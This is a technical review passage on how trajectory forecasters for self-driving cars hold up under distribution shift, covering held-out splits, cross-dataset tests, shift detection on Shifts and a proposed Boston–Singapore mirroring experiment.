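In *SafeShift*, an early example for dangerous traffic, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes on features such as acceleration and time to collision, and held out the top 20%. Recorded collisions are rare because drivers usually react in time, so the score also covers what would have happened if one road user had kept its speed and lane while the others moved as recorded. A scene in which a driver brakes early for a cyclist can therefore get a high score even though there was no collision.

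The table shows the results for two forecasters. The collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path hits.

| | Final error, seen (m) | Final error, unseen (m) | Collision rate, seen | Collision rate, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| A-VRNN | 5.26 | 5.55 | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Recorded paths | – | – | 0.005 | 0.017 |

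MTR's final error stayed the same while its collision rate more than doubled, so a test that reported only distance errors would not have shown the change. However, the split causes part of the increase. Collisions are one of the features in the score, and even the recorded paths "collide" more than three times as often in the unseen scenes. In tight traffic, a predicted path that is 1 m off is also more likely to collide with another road user. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that MTR had trouble because the scenes were unfamiliar.

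Navarro and colleagues turned this approach into a general recipe in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. One function describes each scene, for instance by a danger score, and a second function uses the description to decide which scenes to hold out. Both benchmarks described here use the same pool of about 45,000 Waymo scenes, with roughly 15% held out for testing:

- **EgoSafeShift** adapts the *SafeShift* score to the viewpoint of the recording car and holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest scores.
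- **Environments** turns each map into a network of connected road pieces and calculates a numerical summary of its shape. Software then sorts the summaries into ten clusters and holds out those that are most clearly separated from the rest.

As a control, the researchers also split the scenes at random. The table shows how much higher minFDE₆ was on unseen scenes than on seen ones.

| Model | Random split | Safety-relevant scenes | Unfamiliar road layouts |
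|---|---|---|---|
| NAIVE | 1.24% | 3.04% | −4.55% |
| AutoBot | −0.74% | 21.22% | 36.58% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.26% | 8.09% | 17.49% |
| Wayformer | 0.91% | 11.49% | 7.99% |
| MTR | 0.20% | 10.61% | 7.59% |
| Mean | 0.57% | 10.89% | 13.02% |

The random split shows that ordinary differences between two samples of scenes are small. The rises in the other two columns are much larger, but they reflect both how unfamiliar and how difficult the scenes are.

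The unfamiliar road layouts seem easier to forecast on, because they are mostly long, straight corridors, which are simpler than the junctions in the training data. NAIVE, which receives no map, did better on them. The other four forecasters did 17.4% worse on average. The unfamiliar maps may have worsened their forecasts by more than that, with the easier roads offsetting part of the effect.

To separate the two causes more clearly, researchers could also train a second copy of each forecaster on a random sample of the same size, which would include some dangerous scenes or straight corridors, and test both copies on held-out scenes. If both had the same error, the scenes would simply be hard. If the second copy did better, the difference would show how much error came from unfamiliarity.

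### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in two scores. Both divide a reference error by the forecaster's own error, once for seen scenes and once for unseen ones, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{e_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{e_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

They then average *r* over five measures, including minADE, miss rate and collision rate. For **quality**, the reference is NAIVE's error on the same scenes. For **stability**, it is the error of the same kind of forecaster trained and tested on the random split. A value above 1 means the forecaster did better than the reference.

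For example, Wayformer's final error on the road-layout benchmark was 2.717 m on seen scenes and 2.934 m on unseen ones. NAIVE's errors were 8.042 m and 7.676 m, so the quality ratios are 2.96 and 2.62, and their geometric mean is 2.78. On the random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.306 m and 2.327 m, which gives a stability of 0.82.

The next table averages the published scores over all three benchmarks, including BackgroundAgents.

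| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| NAIVE | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. NAIVE is the most stable model but by far the least accurate, so its stability would be of no use to a planner. Navarro and colleagues point out that the formulas would allow one model to lead on both scores.

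The stability score doesn't directly measure how much a forecaster's error increases from seen to unseen scenes. Suppose that, compared with the random split, a forecaster's error is 20% lower on seen scenes and 25% higher on unseen ones. The two changes cancel in the geometric mean, so its stability is exactly 1, even though its error is 56% higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones. NAIVE's high average comes from the road-layout benchmark, where its final error was lower than on the random split in both groups.

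AutoBot's low stability also needs checking. On the seen scenes of the safety benchmark, its average error (minADE₆) was 2.91 m, higher than its final error (minFDE₆) of 2.76 m. Errors normally grow along a predicted path, so the average should be well below the final error. A fault in the set-up could explain the discrepancy and could also affect AutoBot's other results.

### A rough check of the rankings

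BackgroundAgents is an altered-scene test because it masks irrelevant road users, although it also selects crowded scenes. The same five models were evaluated on all three tests, so their rankings can be compared across tests.

The five models rank in the same order by final error on unseen scenes in all three benchmarks: Wayformer, AutoBot, MTR, SceneTransformer, NAIVE. The random split also gives this order, so the altered scenes may add nothing to what an ordinary test already shows.

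A more useful comparison ranks the models by how much their error rises. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of *n* models as

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The published errors give these correlations between the rise on BackgroundAgents and the rise on each of the unaltered splits:

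| Rise in minFDE₆ | With unfamiliar road layouts | With safety-relevant scenes |
|---|---|---|
| In per cent, five models | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| In metres, five models | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| In per cent, without NAIVE | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| In metres, without NAIVE | 0.8 | 0.4 |

These data are not enough to show whether results on altered scenes predict performance on natural shifts. The answer depends heavily on the unit and on whether NAIVE, which has a much larger starting error, is included. A high correlation could also arise by chance, since 14 of the 120 possible orders of five models give a correlation of 0.7 or more. The researchers trained each model only once per benchmark, and the percentage rises of MTR and Wayformer on BackgroundAgents are nearly equal.

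### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Held-out splits keep the same sensors, annotation and map format. Testing on another dataset changes all three at once, which is closer to what happens when a company uses a forecaster on a new fleet.

The datasets first have to pose the same task. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, converted Argoverse 2 and Waymo scenes into a common format:

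| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Road users to predict | 1 | Up to 8 | 1 |
| Recording car as a target | No | Yes | No |
| Lane boundaries | Yes | Not at junctions | Left out |

A Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so a history of 5 seconds leaves 4.1 seconds to predict. The forecasters were still trained on Argoverse 2 to predict 6 seconds, but the researchers scored only the first 4.1 seconds of each prediction.

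They compared two existing forecasters, Forecast-MAE and the larger QCNet, with a small one of their own called EP. EP represents past movements and lanes as polynomials, which are smooth curves with few parameters, so it can't reproduce every jitter in the data. Of its two main versions, EP-F concentrates on the chosen target during training, while EP-Q learns equally from all road users.

Forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 ranked differently on the Argoverse 2 and Waymo test sets. EP-F was more accurate than EP-Q on Argoverse 2 but less accurate on Waymo. QCNet and Forecast-MAE beat EP on Argoverse 2 but did worse than EP on several measures on Waymo. So even an ordinary test on real data can be a poor predictor of how forecasters rank under a natural shift.

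Yao and colleagues also trained a copy of EP-F on mirrored scenes as well as the originals. Adding the mirrored scenes lowered the final error with a single predicted path from 2.56 m to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2, but raised it from 3.45 m to 3.53 m on Waymo, the new dataset. The differences are small, but training on these synthetic changes did not improve accuracy on the new dataset in this test.

*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025), a follow-up, reversed the direction by training forecasters on Waymo and testing them on Argoverse 2. All of them generalised poorly, although the researchers had expected better generalisation because Waymo supplied 472,235 training examples and Argoverse 2 only 199,908. EP-Q's average error with one predicted path fell by 1.9% when it went from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 78.3% when it went from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

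A comparison with forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 helps explain the rise, because the test data is the same. The table gives minFDE₆ in metres. The middle column is the error on Waymo plus the published rise.

| Forecaster | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.696 | 1.212 | 0.701 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 | 1.369 | 0.792 |
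| EP-F | 0.825 | 1.333 | 0.865 |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.196 | 0.922 |

QCNet's error is almost the same on both datasets when it is trained and tested on the same one. Argoverse 2 is therefore not much harder for it by this measure, and nearly all of its 0.516 m rise in error comes from training on a different dataset. For EP-Q, the last two columns differ by only 0.274 m. Part of QCNet's rise may have a technical cause, because Waymo's maps are larger and the researchers limited QCNet to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements to fit the training into memory.

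It is less clear why the Waymo training data was unsuitable. Yao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is their own conversion, which gave the scenes a 5-second history. Waymo selected its scenes so that something interesting happens after 1.1 seconds, so the longer history may already contain the turn or the braking. To check this, Yao and colleagues divided the distance each road user covered by the distance it would have covered at constant velocity. For the braking car, which travels 16 m in 2 seconds instead of 20 m, this ratio is 0.8. The ratios were more widely spread with the 1.1-second history than with the 5-second one, so the longer history did make the task easier. Forecasters trained on it may have had too few examples of sudden changes.

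The second suggested cause is noise. Waymo's tracks are cleaner than those of Argoverse 2, and a forecaster trained on clean tracks may follow every error in noisy ones. The study doesn't separate these causes from each other or from differences in roads and maps. Adding measured amounts of noise to the Waymo histories would be one way to do this, and a good use of altered scenes.

### Detecting natural shifts

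The Shifts dataset removes some of these confounds because one company's fleet recorded all of it. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) trained forecasters on 388,406 dry-weather scenes from Moscow and tested them on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some with rain, sleet and snow. For an ensemble of five, minADE₅ was 0.777 m on new Moscow scenes and 1.014 m in the other two cities, a rise of 31%. The rise was only 16% on a second shifted set, from Skolkovo, Modiin and Innopolis, so moving to new cities does not raise error by a fixed amount. City and weather also change together, so the overall figures don't separate their effects.

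The ensembles barely detected the shift to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Their uncertainty scores had an AUROC (the chance that a shifted scene scores higher than a familiar one) of 50.9% to 52.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is high in both groups because traffic is so unpredictable everywhere. The labels may also lower the AUROC. They apply to a city and its weather, and a car following a straight lane in Tel Aviv may look just like one in Moscow, so even an ideal detector could fall well short of 100%.

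Later methods use the forecaster's internal descriptions of scenes. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) fits a probability distribution to the descriptions of the training scenes and gives a new scene a high score if its description is improbable under that distribution. This method reached 56.8% on Shifts.

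De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, reached 71.0% using the same trained network. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the observed history into an earlier and a later half.
2. Train an additional output network to predict the later half from the earlier one, leaving the original forecaster unchanged.
3. For a new scene, compare this prediction with the observed later half and calculate the error.
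4. Calculate how strongly the error would change if the values entering the last layer changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the warning score.

The method doesn't need a recording of what happens next, so a car could use it while driving. The gradient matters more than the error, which gave an AUROC of only 51% by itself.

De Vita and colleagues also made held-out splits from the older Argoverse 1 dataset by removing one kind of motion from the training data:

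| Motion removed from training | Best of three simple detectors | *Forecasting the Past* |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speed | 70.8% | 79.2% |

These results are less reliable than the one on Shifts. They varied more between repeated runs, and unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after so much data was removed. Anyone using these scores for an alarm has to know in advance whether a high or a low score is the warning sign.

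The high-speed task also has an easy solution. Training excluded every vehicle whose top speed was above the median, so a rule that checks the observed speed would probably do very well. Turns are harder to detect because a car may start turning only after the moment of prediction, in which case its history may contain nothing unusual for a detector to find.

These percentages can't be ranked against the results of Distelzweig and colleagues, whose mixed ensemble's median uncertainty on most altered versions was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. This is because a median gives little information about the AUROC. If the altered scenes' median is above the original upper quartile, half of the altered scenes score higher than at least 75% of the originals, but the other half could score lower than all of them. The AUROC could then be anything from 37.5% to 100%. The datasets,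 forecasters and warning scores also differ, and natural shifts lack the artefacts of altered scenes.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each test

| | Altered scenes | Held-out split | Another city, same fleet | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the change | High, including its strength | Moderate, through the choice of scenes | Low | Very low |
| Realism | From plausible to impossible | Real scenes | Real scenes | Real scenes |
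| Certainty of the correct answer | Depends on the alteration | High | High | High, apart from annotation errors |
| Cost | Low, often without retraining | New training for each split | New recordings, unless a dataset exists | Conversion and usually new training |
| Main confounds | Artefacts and false information | Harder or easier scenes | Roads, weather and driving customs | The same, plus sensors, annotation and maps |

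Testers can compare each altered scene with its own original. Recordings from different cities, such as Moscow and Tel Aviv, don't contain matching scenes, so tests on natural shifts can only compare groups of scenes.

### An experiment to measure agreement

A fair comparison needs an altered case and a natural case that involve the same kind of change. nuScenes offers a good pair, because traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Researchers could train forecasters on Boston only and test them on four sets of scenes:

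| | Traffic on the right | Traffic on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Original scenes | Mirrored scenes |
| Singapore | Mirrored scenes | Original scenes |

Mirrored Boston is the altered test, and original Singapore is the natural one. Mirrored Singapore shows how much of the natural shift is due to the side of the road people drive on. Suppose a forecaster's error is 1.2 m on Boston, 1.8 m on mirrored Boston, 2.4 m on Singapore and 1.6 m on mirrored Singapore. The altered test raises the error by 50%, and the natural shift raises it by 100%. Within the natural shift, the change of city raises the error by a third (from 1.2 m to 1.6 m), and left-hand traffic raises it by a further 50% (from 1.6 m to 2.4 m). For this forecaster, mirroring Boston would have predicted the exact percentage increase from left-hand traffic, but not the full increase from moving to Singapore.

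The researchers would calculate both rises for every forecaster and then the rank correlation between them. Five forecasters would be too few, because the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.7 would run from about −0.5 to 0.98. With twenty, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. Twenty versions of one design would still not be enough, since they would probably share the same weaknesses. Forecasters trained on mirrored scenes would need a separate analysis because mirrored Boston would resemble their training data.

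Researchers should train each forecaster several times, because results can vary between training runs. They could then calculate an interval for the correlation that reflects this variation by repeatedly drawing a random set of recordings and one training run per forecaster, and recalculating the correlation each time. The repeated runs also indicate the highest agreement to expect between altered and natural tests. If two runs of the same forecasters on the same test give rankings that correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between altered and natural tests is close to the limit.

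The researchers should also control for ordinary accuracy. They could repeat the analysis among forecasters with similar errors on Boston, or subtract the rise that each forecaster's Boston error would predict. They should report results in both metres and per cent, given how much the unit changed the correlations between the three Waymo benchmarks.

The mirror pair would answer the question for only one alteration. Other pairs could match removed states with the output of a real tracker, and shortened maps with maps that a car builds from its own sensors. Reversed and shuffled histories have no natural counterpart, so the best available test is whether results on them predict the ranking on at least one natural shift.

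A final comparison would rank the same forecasters on two natural shifts, such as Singapore and a different dataset. If those two rankings correlate at only 0.4, then an altered test that also correlates at 0.4 with a natural one predicts the ranking about as well as real recordings from elsewhere do.
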